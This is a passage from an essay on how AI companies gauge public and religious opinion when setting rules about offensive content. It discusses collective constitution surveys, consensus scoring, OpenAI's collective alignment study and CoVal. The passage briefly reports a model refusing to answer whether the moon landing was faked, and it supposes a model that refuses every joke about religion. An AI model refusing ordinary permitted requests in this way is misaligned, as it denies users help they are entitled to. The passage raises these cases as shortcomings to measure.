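In an earlier round, the BBFC asked viewers about the 12A rating of *The Woman in Black*, a ghost story that had drawn more complaints than any other film in the previous four years. Of those viewers, 89% supported the rating and only 11% thought it should have been higher. An AI company that adjusted its model whenever complaints rose would be responding to a small and unusual group of users. Complaints are still useful for finding items to put in the next survey.

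Opinion doesn't always move in one direction. In New Zealand, the broadcasting regulator's late-2025 survey found less tolerance for strong language than four years earlier, partly reversing a long-term softening (BSA, *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting*, 2026). A company that expected the softening to continue would have relaxed its rules just as the public became stricter.

### What AI companies have tried

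Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-documented attempt to train a model on the public's principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the national population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant material, which left 275 statements.

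The researchers grouped participants by how they voted, much as a multi-key model finds groups without using religion, and this produced two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it, a measure called group-aware consensus. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which set the cut-off score at .723.

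Multiplying the groups' support rates gives each group a partial veto. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one support a statement, 88% of all participants support it, but it scores .71 and fails. A statement supported by 85% of the larger group and 86% of the smaller one has less support overall, but it scores .73 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most of the participants would govern. The scoring method partly answers this, because a large group can't outvote one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only the groups that the analysis finds. If the whole country were divided into two groups, observant Jews or Muslims would be a small part of a much larger group. Dividing people into more groups would create the opposite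 problem. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores .81 with two groups and .66 with four, so it would fail only because there were more groups.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often told the model what to do than what to avoid. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights based on this research, according to its model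 card for Claude 3 (2024).

The project did not address how to weigh conflicting principles, and Huang and colleagues left that to the model. This is a serious gap when setting rules about offence, because "be respectful" and "be objective" may require different replies to the same question about a prophet.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about particular replies instead of general principles, an approach closer to a CCT study. After pilots, it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best reply is debatable, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained why. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

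People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed its rules on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to individuals, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants had judged each reply separately, but OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks that no single reply would reveal, such as mass political manipulation.

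*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind people's choices in the same exercise. Participants rated criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The researchers published a full set of about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that contradict each other, and a core set of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

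One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. The full set includes a request for Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core set leaves out both and includes only requests for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. A company that used only the core set would not know that people had disagreed about including religion.

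To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Replies that met more of the criteria won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons. Against the crowd's overall ranking, the full set of criteria predicted 75% of comparisons correctly and the core set 76%. But a test against the overall ranking can't detect a loss to a minority whose preferences hardly affect it, so this result doesn't show that dropping the conflicting criteria was harmless. The researchers also warn that the core set often reflects dominant views.

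Anthropic has recently put more effort into consulting religious thinkers. ABC News reports that the company has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, though it has not listed the traditions. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) describes meetings with dozens of scholars, many of whom signed non-disclosure agreements. The company wanted advice on moral traditions and raised the possibility that its models are conscious. Such conversations can bring up distinctions that survey writers might not think of, but they can't show how many ordinary believers a model's reply would offend. The confidentiality also makes it harder for those believers to find out what participants said on their behalf.

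None of these exercises estimated a separate norm for each religious community. OpenAI suggests that future work could create several defaults reflecting different perspectives and values, and researchers could use CCT to help decide whether a community's answers are coherent enough to support a default.

Any company that does this should also go back to the communities afterwards to check the results. OpenAI did not show its final proposals to participants, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed the public's principles. A company could write each rule with one good and one bad example, train the model, and test it on prompts held back from the original survey. About 30 informants from each community could judge the new replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Users who had asked for similar replies should judge them too, since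 a model that refuses every joke about religion would score well if the company measured only offence.
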